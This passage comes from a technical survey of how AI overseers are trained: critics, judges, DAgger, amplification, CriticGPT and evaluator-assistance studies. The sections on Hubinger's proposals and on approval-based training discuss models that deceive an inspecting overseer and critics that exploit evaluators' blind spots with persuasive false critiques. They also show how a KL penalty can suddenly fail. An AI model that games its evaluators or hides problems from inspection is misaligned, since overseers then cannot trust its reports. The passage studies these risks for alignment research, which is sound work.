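2. Run the task under mixed control. At round $t$, the expert's policy $\pi^*$ gets a share $\beta_t$ of the decisions and the model $\hat\pi_t$ gets the rest, which *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) writes as $\pi_t = \beta_t \pi^* + (1-\beta_t)\hat\pi_t$.
3. Have the expert label every situation that came up with the action the expert would have taken there.
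4. Add these labels to all the earlier data, train again on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

After a few rounds, the data include the run with the wrong package, labeled with what a competent overseer would do at step 11.

The guarantee improves to roughly $\mu e T$, where $e$ is now the error rate in situations that the model itself reaches. The factor $\mu$ is the most loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct any mistake within one step, $\mu$ is 1 and the example's bound falls from 100 to 1. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, $\mu$ is 100 and the bound returns to 100. DAgger's theoretical advantage is therefore largest for reversible mistakes, which is a problem for safety work because some mistakes, such as deleting a database with no backup, are permanent.

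DAgger also needs an expert who can label many situations. Ross and colleagues used a human's actions to teach a program to steer a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, but for Super Mario Bros. the expert was a near-optimal planning program, which can label any number of situations. With fifty runs of 100 steps, a person would have to label 5,000 situations in each round, about four times as many steps as Guo and colleagues recorded in their whole study.

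Applying the method to an overseer requires people to correct the overseer's mistakes rather than the agent's. When a person takes over from a web agent, the record shows the right action in a situation that the agent reached, which helps improve the agent. To improve the overseer, people have to label runs that the trained overseer was supervising, including what happened after it missed something. Because these runs have to continue after a miss, they belong in a sandbox where the agent can't do real damage. A person with a veto could make live runs safer, but each veto would cut off the part of the run that the overseer most needs to learn from.

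### When plain cloning is enough

For more than a decade, many researchers saw the gap between $eT^2$ and $eT$ as a reason to prefer interactive methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues showed that the gap is smaller than it looked and disappears under some conditions.

The older analysis counted wrong steps. Theirs asks how often a run contains any departure from the expert at all. Call that probability $\rho$. If the total cost of a run can't exceed $R$, the extra cost can't exceed $R\rho$, however badly things go after the first departure. They then prove that cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss in the formula at the start of this section, keeps $\rho$ small. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, $n$ recorded runs give, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

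$$\text{extra cost} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent. The length of the run doesn't appear. If every step can cost up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, as DAgger's does when mistakes are easy to undo. If the whole run can cost at most 1, it doesn't grow with $T$ at all.

This doesn't contradict the worked example. A clone that independently errs on 1% of steps still goes wrong somewhere in 63% of 100-step runs. Foster and colleagues argue that the amount of data the older argument required to limit errors to about 1% of steps is enough, up to a constant factor, to limit them to about 1% of runs. In the example, that makes the extra cost about 1.

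The theorem has conditions, and human evaluators meet some of them better than others:

- The model must use the logarithmic loss. Language models normally do.
- The same parameters must serve every step, so that the number of possible policies doesn't balloon as runs get longer. This also holds for language models. With separate parameters for each step, the quadratic growth returns and DAgger can help again.
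- Some setting of the parameters must reproduce the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues have extensions for when this fails, but it's a strong assumption about a person.
- The expert must be deterministic. People aren't, and a pool of annotators who disagree, like Modgil's, certainly isn't.

The last condition probably matters most here. When the expert's choices vary, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$ if every step is scored. The error also shrinks more slowly, with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. They show that the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to $T$ if the variation makes little difference to the outcome. That would cover an evaluator who sometimes asks a harmless extra question, but hardly one who occasionally approves a dangerous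 command.

Querying the expert doesn't overcome the difficulty in these hard cases either, because the lower bounds also apply to methods that do so. An inconsistent expert will keep giving inconsistent labels, which is another reason to rewrite an unclear task before paying for more data.

Foster and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. In a simulated walking task, the clone's shortfall stayed the same as runs got longer, and in the Atari game BeamRider it shrank slightly. Results for text generation were more mixed, though length had little effect overall. However, the experts in the walking and Atari tasks were trained programs. Foster and colleagues also accept that interactive methods probably have practical benefits that the theory leaves out. A reasonable way to train an overseer would be to clone the expert first, run the clone in a sandbox, and add correction rounds only if its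 mistakes cluster after earlier ones.

### Going beyond the demonstrators

Even a perfect clone of an evaluator is not enough for work that no single evaluator can check. Ought's 2018 plan for such work follows iterated amplification, an idea from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was then on Ought's board.

Suppose a person has to check the summary of a 400-page report in 15 minutes and can't do it alone. Two assistants who each check one part and report back help the person do better, but the check then takes three people. The developer therefore trains a fast model to give directly the answer that the group of three would have given. In the next round, the person gets two copies of that model as assistants, each about as good as the first group, and the developer trains a new model on the answers of this stronger group.

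Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for a human who answers questions with access to a model $M$. His term for repeatedly training $M$ to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ is imitative amplification. If imitation were perfect and each human had two copies of $M$, then after $n$ rounds the model would do the work of $S_n = 1 + 2S_{n-1}$ people, with $S_0 = 1$. After ten rounds it would do the work of 2,047 people, although each group would contain only one human and two copies of $M$.

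Ought explained that automating most of the individual steps in the full tree of people isn't enough, so the model has to replace whole branches. Automating 90% of the steps cuts the human work to a tenth, but the tree doubles with every level, so the saving allows only about three more levels. When the fast model replaces a branch, it learns only which answer goes with which question, and the visible intermediate steps that drew some people to the workspaces are lost. Ought therefore suggested that the slower group should inspect the inside of the model as well as its answers, and said that this kind of copying would almost certainly be difficult in some domains.

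In one version of this inspection that Hubinger describes, the overseer is $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, a human helped by copies of the model $M$. Each time the training target changes, the overseer checks $M$ for catastrophic or deceptive behaviour. A deceptive model behaves well in order to pass the inspection. The overseer can give $M$ hostile inputs and study its internal workings. Because the human has copies of $M$ to help, the overseer is at least as capable as anything $M$ was trained to imitate.

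That's less reassuring than it sounds. Hubinger points out that the model may become stronger than its targets if it finds a more efficient way to do what they do, and that hiding a problem may be easier than finding one. He also considers training the model directly on the overseer's judgement of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. This could steer the model away from deception before any develops, but it could also make the model's inner workings hard to read if that is the easiest way to pass.

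*Ought's* small steps are each safe because a person understood them. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* raises a deeper objection to building evaluators this way, arguing that a large group can understand things that none of its members do, so the members' good intentions don't ensure that the group's are good. It compares the group to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for producing Chinese replies. The room can order dinner in Chinese, but the person inside has no way to make it order the dish they want. Christiano answered that his case for alignment doesn't depend on a system inheriting alignment from its parts.

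A model that copied the judges in Ought's film-review experiment would also copy the ordinary mistakes they made when the decisive clue was elsewhere. The next round would then use that model as an assistant.

### When the model can't copy the human

Imitation is attractive for safety because a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do," as Christiano put it in his blog post *Against mimicry*. It won't plot to take over the world if you wouldn't do so in its position. Christiano took this reasoning seriously but argued against it, because real systems can't copy people exactly.

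In his example, a human shows a robot how to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can, however, knock the pile over just as the human does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot therefore imitates the human best by failing every time.

The cloning loss shows why. Averaged over the records, it is

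$$-0.95 \log \pi(\text{fast stack}) - 0.05 \log \pi(\text{collapse}).$$

The robot can't stack fast, so its probability for the first outcome stays near zero whatever it learns. It can improve only the second term, by failing as often as possible. Stacking slowly doesn't appear in the formula because the human never did it, and any probability the robot gives to it makes the loss worse.

A similar problem could arise with critiques. An expert reviewer might find a subtle bug in most code changes and write "looks fine" about the rest. A small model trained to imitate the reviewer could copy "looks fine" perfectly even if it can't find the subtle bugs. The developer would want it to write a clumsier comment instead, such as "I can't tell whether this loop ends; please test it with an empty list". Imitation wouldn't train the model to write this, because the expert never would.

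Christiano had answers to the easier objections, such as that people are bad at operating the robot by hand. He suggested that they demonstrate with the help of another AI system and that the robot imitate the pair. But that help doesn't fix a learner that can't match the demonstrations.

Readers discussed how often that will be the case in the comments on issue 62 of Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (August 2019). One doubted that models would lack the capacity to copy a person, and suggested a measure of distance on which a slow stack counts as close to a fast one. That would solve the block problem, but it's much less clear what measure would work for written answers, where changing one word can make a correct critique wrong. Others replied that even a model with enough capacity may fail to copy a person because it has too little data, because training gets stuck on a poor solution,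 or because it has never come across anything like the human's strategy.

Christiano said he had mostly been thinking of amplification, in which the group to be copied gets stronger with every round. A large enough model might copy one person well, but at some point it will fail to match the group. On this view, the problem gets worse just as the scheme starts to become useful.

One conclusion from the exchange was that when human and learner differ, the learner gets the right incentives from optimising for people's evaluation of each step, but not from imitating how people do each step. A person scoring the robot's attempts will give a slow stack high marks and a collapse low ones, even if they have never stacked slowly themselves. In notes added to the 2018 talk, Ought's speaker came to a similar view, writing that "ultimately you probably need RL [reinforcement learning] to be competitive".

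### Optimising for approval

Hubinger calls the corresponding version of the scheme approval-based amplification. The model learns to produce whatever $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ approves of most, rather than to imitate $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$. Like other models trained on preferences, it may write criticisms that no human in the data would have written. Training on approval scores may also make better use of each human judgement than comparing the model's output with one recorded answer.

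The model may also produce criticisms that only look good. If the people who score a critique can't check it, a confident false one might score higher than a hesitant true one, and training will favour it. Hubinger notes that the damage depends on how soon a bad idea is found out. A critique that points to a non-existent line of code will fool a rater for a minute, but one that misjudges the long-term risk of a design could keep its high score for years, during which the method would look better than it is.

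Amplification makes this harder to contain. With imitation, the process ideally ends in a tree of only people consulting one another, and whoever runs it can at least choose and instruct them. With approval, the tree also contains models, each optimizing for the approval of the humans and models below it. Models of the same kind also help those humans decide what to approve. Hubinger thinks it would be difficult to guarantee anything about such a tree.

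The 2019 commenters saw the same danger from the side of the training algorithm. If the evaluator has a blind spot, enough reinforcement learning will find it. Imitation doesn't search for blind spots in this way, and one participant wondered why anyone would switch. Christiano's suggestions included keeping the model close to an earlier attempt at imitation. In the usual form, training maximises

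$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}}),$$

where $r$ is the approval score, KL measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from the clone's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the clone would produce a certain misleading critique once in a million attempts, and the evaluator scores it 1 and everything else 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model produces it about 2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, it produces it 99.8% of the time. So the penalty may hold for a long while as a developer lowers $\beta$, then fail quite suddenly. The penalty also suppresses useful discoveries as strongly as tricks, since the slow stack and the clumsy but honest code comment are rare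 under the clone too.

Christiano thought such measures might help but would be tricky, and he had a more basic reason for not giving up on approval. He argued that even after training, a competitive system will need to search many possible actions for the one that scores best. The blind spots would then matter anyway, so somebody has to fix them. The reply was that a search run by the overseer is likely to be safer than one run by the training algorithm, because the overseer knows the situation and can limit the search to suit it. Neither side had experiments to settle this.

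Hubinger mentions a compromise in a footnote. The human first works out what they would have done, then scores how close the model's answer comes to it. In theory this leads back to the tree of people, with the human's judgment of closeness replacing a crude word-by-word comparison. But the human has to do the work before scoring it, so this method saves much less effort than approval alone, and that saving was what made approval attractive.

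How much this dispute matters depends on which evaluator a developer is training. A judge that outputs one word and is rewarded for matching a trusted check's verdict can't raise its reward by being persuasive, although the reward is only as good as those verdicts. A model that writes critiques for people to rate carries a much greater risk, since it can win approval by being persuasive. An intervention model falls in between. Its choice to block or allow is easy to compare with a label, but its explanation can win approval in the same way as any other critique.

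## Models that write critiques for human evaluators

A model that writes critiques, or critic, can learn by copying critiques that people wrote or from people's ratings of its own critiques. OpenAI used the first method in 2022 for critiques of summaries and the second in 2024 for critiques of computer code. Both projects tested whether the critiques helped human evaluators, which later projects on critics have done less often.

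### One model, five tasks

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues worked on topic-based summarisation, in which a summary covers one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Paid contractors wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries about over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles. The researchers then trained a single language model on five tasks together.

| Task | What the model received | What it had to produce | Training examples |
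|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Passage, question | A summary | 6,235 |
| Detect | Passage, question, answer | Whether the answer has a flaw | 31,279 |
| Critique | Passage, question, answer | A description of one flaw | 15,277 |
| Assess | Passage, question, answer, critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful | 41,724 |
| Refine | Passage, question, answer and, half the time, a critique | A better answer | 14,323 |

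A separate critic might have been weaker than the model it criticised. When the same model writes and critiques, it should be able to point out any mistake it could detect while writing.

Most of these tasks need a model's output to work on, so the data came in rounds:

1. Contractors wrote questions and summaries, and a first model learned to write summaries.
2. That model wrote new summaries. Contractors marked each one as flawed or not, described the flaws and wrote improved versions. A second model learned from all of this.
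3. The second model wrote between 8 and 16 critiques of each summary, and contractors marked the helpful ones.

As in DAgger, people labelled the model's own outputs. The instructions were to point out one specific flaw per critique and not to write remarks like "This answer could be better".

All the training was behavioural cloning, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that a critic trained this way will probably write only what some contractor would have written. It can still help, because a contractor may overlook a flaw that they would have noticed on another day.

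### The assistance experiment

The main experiment used summaries written by the model, by people doing their best, and by people who deliberately included a serious flaw that was hard to spot. Contractors looked for flaws in each of these three kinds with or without help, which made six conditions. Six contractors worked on each question, one per condition, with no time limit.

Assisted contractors saw eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates, with the ones it rated most helpful at the top. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted. On the model's own summaries, unassisted contractors found something to criticise 54% of the time, and assisted contractors 78% of the time. With assistance, the average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

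People might have made more criticisms with assistance simply because they accepted whatever the model suggested. The deliberately flawed summaries provide a check, because their writers had recorded what was wrong with them. Contractors found the planted flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points on each figure. The writers also judged the contractors' other critiques, and considered 71% of the assisted ones valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

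The number of invalid critiques rose even though that percentage stayed stable. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, so the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The evaluators therefore gained roughly two valid critiques for every extra invalid one. That seems a good trade if somebody checks the critiques later, but a worse one if they go straight into training data.

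Even with help, contractors missed more than half of the planted flaws. The task was also fairly easy, taking a person about ten minutes at most, and Saunders and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to harder tasks.

Assistance worked less well when contractors had to compare answers, the kind of judgement developers most often use to train a scoring model. Saunders and colleagues treated the combined opinion of five unaided people as the truth and measured whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Human critiques clearly did, but the gains from the model's critiques were small and within the noise. The team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling. In a separate test, people rated the model's critiques as substantially less helpful than human ones.

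### Flaws the model could detect but not state

The "detect" task scores each summary by how likely it is to contain a flaw. To test whether the model could also describe those flaws, Saunders and colleagues used two methods to choose between pairs of summaries that the model had written.

The first method kept the summary with the lower flaw score. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the summary with the milder criticism won. The chosen summary was then up against one picked at random from the same pair. Half the time this is the same summary, which counts as a tie, or half a win. Even a perfect method therefore can't win more than

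$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 75\%$$

of these contests.

Choosing by flaw score gave better summaries than choosing by critique, so the critiques left out some of what the model could detect. The difference in summary quality stayed about the same as models got larger. On artificial tasks, flaw scores also did better for logic puzzles, but critiques did better for addition and reading comprehension, perhaps because a program had checked the critiques and thrown out the false ones.

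This gap could matter a lot for safety because, if developers train a model to produce work that survives criticism, the flaws most likely to remain are those that critics can't explain to people. But the gap doesn't prove that the model had found a specific flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a careless contractor's writing style, which would be a good reason to expect a flaw without having found one.

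A critic can also reveal flaws that a detector would miss. If nobody knows about a common security hole, people will label code that contains it as safe, and a detector trained on those labels will learn to classify it as safe too. A critic might still describe the hole, and a programmer who reads the description could confirm it.

### CriticGPT and tampering

Rating a critique is difficult if the rater doesn't know what it should have found. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, dealt with this by having contractors plant the bugs. They called the procedure tampering and used it to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family of models:

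1. A contractor takes code written by ChatGPT, inserts a subtle bug, and describes it as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times and checks that it misses the bug at least once.
3. The contractor ranks three critiques written by models alongside their own description of the bug. They also record whether each critique caught the bug, missed another serious problem, raised a nitpick or invented a problem.
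4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The contractor's description is a recorded demonstration of a good critique. Raters compare CriticGPT's critiques with it, but CriticGPT doesn't learn to copy it. Raters agreed with one another more often when they had the description. Critics trained without tampered code did much worse, although GPT-4 rather than people judged that comparison.

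McAleese and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the check in the second step, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find. They also twice replaced the critic that contractors had to beat during the project, so that the bugs would stay difficult as critics improved.

The finished critic can be more or less talkative. A search procedure makes it quote a piece of the code and comment on it, keeps the most promising continuations, and repeats. It generates 28 critiques this way and returns the one with the highest value of

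$$r + \lambda h,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted pieces of code, and $\lambda$ is how much the user values another comment. Raising $\lambda$ finds more bugs but also produces more false claims. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training other models.

### What CriticGPT found and what it invented

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs in code than human reviewers did, and raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each example. They made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

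CriticGPT had a smaller advantage on real bugs, which were mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself and a contractor had already caught. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these bugs to human ones in 63% of comparisons. Without the search procedure, CriticGPT could be less thorough on them than ordinary ChatGPT, because training on planted bugs had biased it against reporting several kinds of error that contractors rarely planted.

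CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and nitpicks much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. One of its comments on a short encryption program described a problem that wasn't there.

Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its draft critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more thorough than those of unaided contractors. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they were no more thorough but contained fewer false claims. Raters preferred them to unaided human critiques in 60% of comparisons, about the same rate as for CriticGPT alone. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false claims.

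McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. A second reviewer without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. The reviewers had also read its argument before deciding, so their lower ratings weren't necessarily right.

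The result was worse in a stricter test, where critiques didn't significantly help contractors choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem. One solution passed the official tests, and contractors had 20 minutes to pick it without running any code. To get problems this difficult, the researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times until it produced a correct solution, while the critic had only one attempt at finding what was wrong with the incorrect one. This result deserves more weight than the preference figures because the evaluators' choices could be checked against a known right answer.

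The project also complicates the earlier work on detecting and stating flaws. McAleese and colleagues trained separate detectors to tell whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the best detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A detector's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a critic can find, so comparing the two is an unreliable way to measure how many flaws a model detects but does not state.

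### A reviewer that people will keep using

By late 2025, OpenAI had trained a successor that could search a whole code repository and run programs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that it reviewed more than 100,000 outside code changes a day in October 2025. They made it less thorough so that a larger share of its comments would be correct, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

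Their reasoning is easy to put into numbers. Let $p$ be the chance that a comment is correct, $S$ the cost it saves if so, $V$ the cost of checking it, and $F$ the further damage from a false alarm. A comment is worth making when $pS - V - (1-p)F > 0$, which means

$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes. If fixing the bug now saves an hour, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If fixing it now saves only 5 minutes, the comment isn't worth making even when it's certain to be correct.

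A critic that grades code during training can raise false alarms without wasting a person's time. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat grading for training and writing critiques for people as separate jobs, and they let the training critic be oversensitive. This is sensible, and it means that a critic's success at improving models is weak evidence of whether people will find it useful.

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. These numbers are encouraging, but there was no control group, and the numbers exclude the bugs that the reviewer missed. An author may also accept a comment because it is easier than arguing with it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

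### Critics trained to help other models

Much of the research since 2025 instead aims to produce criticism that helps a model improve its own answer. Among these projects, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of human-written feedback. The researchers recruited more than 7,000 annotators, who wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each answer and weren't allowed to use language models. The researchers then trained a feedback model to imitate the annotators, using data on 81,642 answers.

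Three to five people commented on each answer, and Wang and colleagues kept the three whose overall ratings agreed best, because they had found in early examples that outliers were usually mistaken. But this filter can discard the comments a critic most needs to learn from. If four people call an answer perfect and a fifth finds a subtle error, the fifth is the outlier, and the filter removes that comment.

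The feedback model was one part of a system in which other models wrote and edited the answers. The system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, slightly higher than OpenAI's o1-preview at the time. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the feedback helps a person judge an answer.

*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a way to record better critiques. Annotators correct a video caption by writing a critique that a model follows to produce the final caption. If the annotator forgets an error or doesn't explain how to fix it, the final caption will probably still be wrong, and the annotator can see this immediately.

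Other projects use little or no human criticism. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a critic for code that learns from whether the revised program runs correctly. *Critique-RL* (2025) adds a separate first stage that teaches the critic to tell good answers from bad ones before it learns to give useful feedback. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, an August 2026 preprint, rewards a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the model revising the answer follows it, and that aspect of the answer improves. *EnGRICH*, an October 2026 preprint, does use human critiques, but turns them into general criteria that can guide training on examples where nobody wrote a critique.

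Critiques that help a model improve an answer may not help a person evaluate it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a weaker model raised a stronger model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 61.6% to 72.1%. But some of the useful critiques were written about a different answer to the same question. They probably helped by pointing out common mistakes or suggesting a better approach. A critique of a different answer wouldn't help a person decide whether the answer in front of them is correct, and it could mislead them by describing mistakes that answer doesn't contain.

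### Do people correct the assistant's mistakes?

The best controlled evidence on evaluators comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers judged whether sentences written by Google's language model Gemini were accurate. A trained assistant could search the web, quote evidence, explain its reasoning and give a verdict, and different groups of workers saw different parts of its output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. The assistant judged 60.5% of these correctly, while the majority vote of unaided people was correct on 71.3%.

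Showing people the search results and quoted evidence, without the assistant's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly raised individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, but people did about as well as they did without help when it was wrong.

People who saw the reasoning and verdict as well reached 86% when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Overall, these effects roughly cancelled out. If the assistant is right in a fraction $q$ of cases, and people gain $g$ points of accuracy in those cases and lose $l$ points in the rest, the overall effect is

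$$qg - (1-q)l.$$

With $q = 0.605$ and a gain of about 15 points, a loss of 23 points would cancel the benefit. But the assistant was right on 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences. If the same gains and losses applied there, accuracy would rise by about 10 points. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the reasoning and verdict helped a great deal, even though people would still be failing on the sentences the assistant got wrong, which are the ones where they were needed.

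*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, an October 2026 preprint by Shi, Christ and colleagues, found this pattern on a larger scale, in 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight datasets. With the kinds of help tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy went up. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a May 2026 preprint, people saw the model's two most likely answers to questions where it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

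None of this directly tests a critic like CriticGPT, which points out flaws and doesn't vouch for an answer. But a critique usually presents a conclusion and an argument for it, which resembles the help that misled people in Jain and colleagues' experiment. A person can rely too much on such a critic by accepting a false criticism, or by checking less carefully when it finds nothing. It would be worth testing a version that only highlights the suspicious lines and the relevant documentation, and leaves the person to work out what's wrong.

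In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged a model's answers, critiques of those answers, and critiques of the critiques. In mathematics, a small model answered 46.1% of questions correctly, people judging its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people judging critiques of its answers were right 56.3% of the time. Confidence mostly rose too, but that isn't evidence of better evaluation. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display for checking an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

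Any benefit may also wear off. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quoted evidence no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and showing the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made people significantly less accurate than they were alone. A team that gives its evaluators a critic should therefore have some of them continue to work without it, and compare the two groups separately on the cases the critic gets wrong.

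## Models that grade finished work

A judge model can grade thousands of essays or agent runs in a day without anyone reading them, whereas a person still has to decide the grade when using a critic model.

### Turning a verdict into training data

Suppose a user asks a web agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent finds the right cereal, adds it to the cart and stops without paying. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a run like this that a judge built on GPT-4o marked as a success.

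A developer who wants a better judge first decides what version of the agent's run it will read. This version, called the rendering, might contain the agent's actions, its written reasoning, a screenshot of the last page, or a summary of how each page changed. If the rendering leaves out the page that shows whether an order went through, the judge lacks the evidence to tell. The developer also chooses the label, which might be "success" or "failure" for the whole run, a grade from 1 to 6, or a mark at each step. The trained model then produces a score, usually a probability or a grade, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. One judge that Lù and colleagues tested rates runs from 1 to 5 and counts 4 or above as a success.

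A dataset can record an expert's verdict without recording how the expert reached it. An expert checking the cereal run might open the shop's order history, find no order and mark the run as failed. If the dataset stores only "failed", a model trained on it learns to predict that label from the rendering, using any pattern that works on the training data. It might learn that runs ending in a confident message usually succeed. The model would need records of people opening the order history to learn to do the same.

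### Essay scoring

Automated essay scoring is the oldest use of judge models. The training data are essays and human raters' grades, with no record of how the raters read the essays or what they noticed.

The usual measure of success is quadratic weighted kappa, which *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) adopts as its main measure in a synthesis of research on language models. It compares two sets of scores for the same essays:

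$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference}}{\text{average squared difference expected by chance}}.$$

A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Before using a model, a testing organisation has to decide how much agreement is enough. It can set a fixed minimum, or it can require the model to agree with human raters about as well as they agree with one another. These rules can give different answers. Suppose each human score is the essay's true quality plus a random error, and that raters' errors are independent. If quality has variance $V$ and the errors have variance $N$, then

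$$\kappa_{\text{two humans}} = \frac{V}{V+N}, \qquad \kappa_{\text{perfect model and human}} = \frac{2V}{2V+N}.$$

If two humans agree at 0.70, a perfect model would agree with either of them at 0.82, because only one of the two scores contains random error. A model that only matches human agreement may therefore still have considerable room to improve. With a fixed minimum of 0.70, even a perfect model would fail where humans agree at only 0.50, because it would reach just 0.67. Where humans agree at 0.90, a model could pass and still be much less reliable than a human rater.

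Reporting both figures for the same essays makes sense. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of 890 agreement figures for language models scoring children's short answers, includes human agreement as a variable. The figures come from only ten test questions, so they are weaker evidence about new questions than their number suggests.

A model can have a high kappa with human raters and still reward the wrong things. If longer essays in the training data tended to get better grades, the model could learn to overvalue length. It would then make the same mistake consistently, whereas a tired rater's mistakes are scattered among students. Agreement would look good on essays written before anyone knew about the mistake, then fall once students started padding. A developer can test for this by adding paragraphs that say nothing new to weak essays and checking whether their scores rise.

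A cautious way to use a model is as a second reader. A person and the model score each essay separately, and another person reads it if their scores differ by more than a set amount. This catches many errors made by only one of them, but not errors they share. If both overvalue length, a padded essay gets an undeserved grade without a third reading.

Research with language models suggests that training on human scores helps. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison in which GPT-3.5, trained on human scores, agreed with raters better than GPT-4, a stronger model with no such training. In other work from that year, GPT-4 had a weighted kappa of only 0.58 for one group of learners when prompted without examples. Both models are now old. More recently, Gayed (2026) trained the open-weight models Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on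 480 essays from the testing organisation ETS. According to the same review, open-weight models can match or beat proprietary ones at scoring to a rubric, and larger models aren't reliably better.

The review also reports that the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell between two dates, perhaps because of updates to the model. In an exam, two students could then get different grades for equally good essays written months apart. Anyone using a prompted commercial model as a judge should stay on one version if possible and keep checking its scores against new human scores.

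### DeepMind's playroom

DeepMind tried a similar approach with agents that move and talk. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), pairs of people played in a simulated 3D room full of toys and furniture. One person improvised an instruction, such as "please lift the object next to the magenta table", and the other carried it out. DeepMind recorded 610,608 of these episodes and trained agents to imitate the players.

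Human raters then watched recordings and marked each one as successful or unsuccessful. They could skip backwards and forwards, and the display left out the time before the instruction. For a successful episode, they also marked when the player first succeeded. The dataset therefore contains the verdict and a clue to what the rater based it on, but no record of how the rater checked.

Individual labels for recordings of people matched the majority label for the episode 88% or 92% of the time, depending on which player the raters were judging. For the best agent, they matched 88% of the time in both roles. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, was between 84% and 90% for people and for every agent. These figures are somewhat inflated because each rater's own label counts towards the majority, so even three raters flipping coins would each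 match it 75% of the time.

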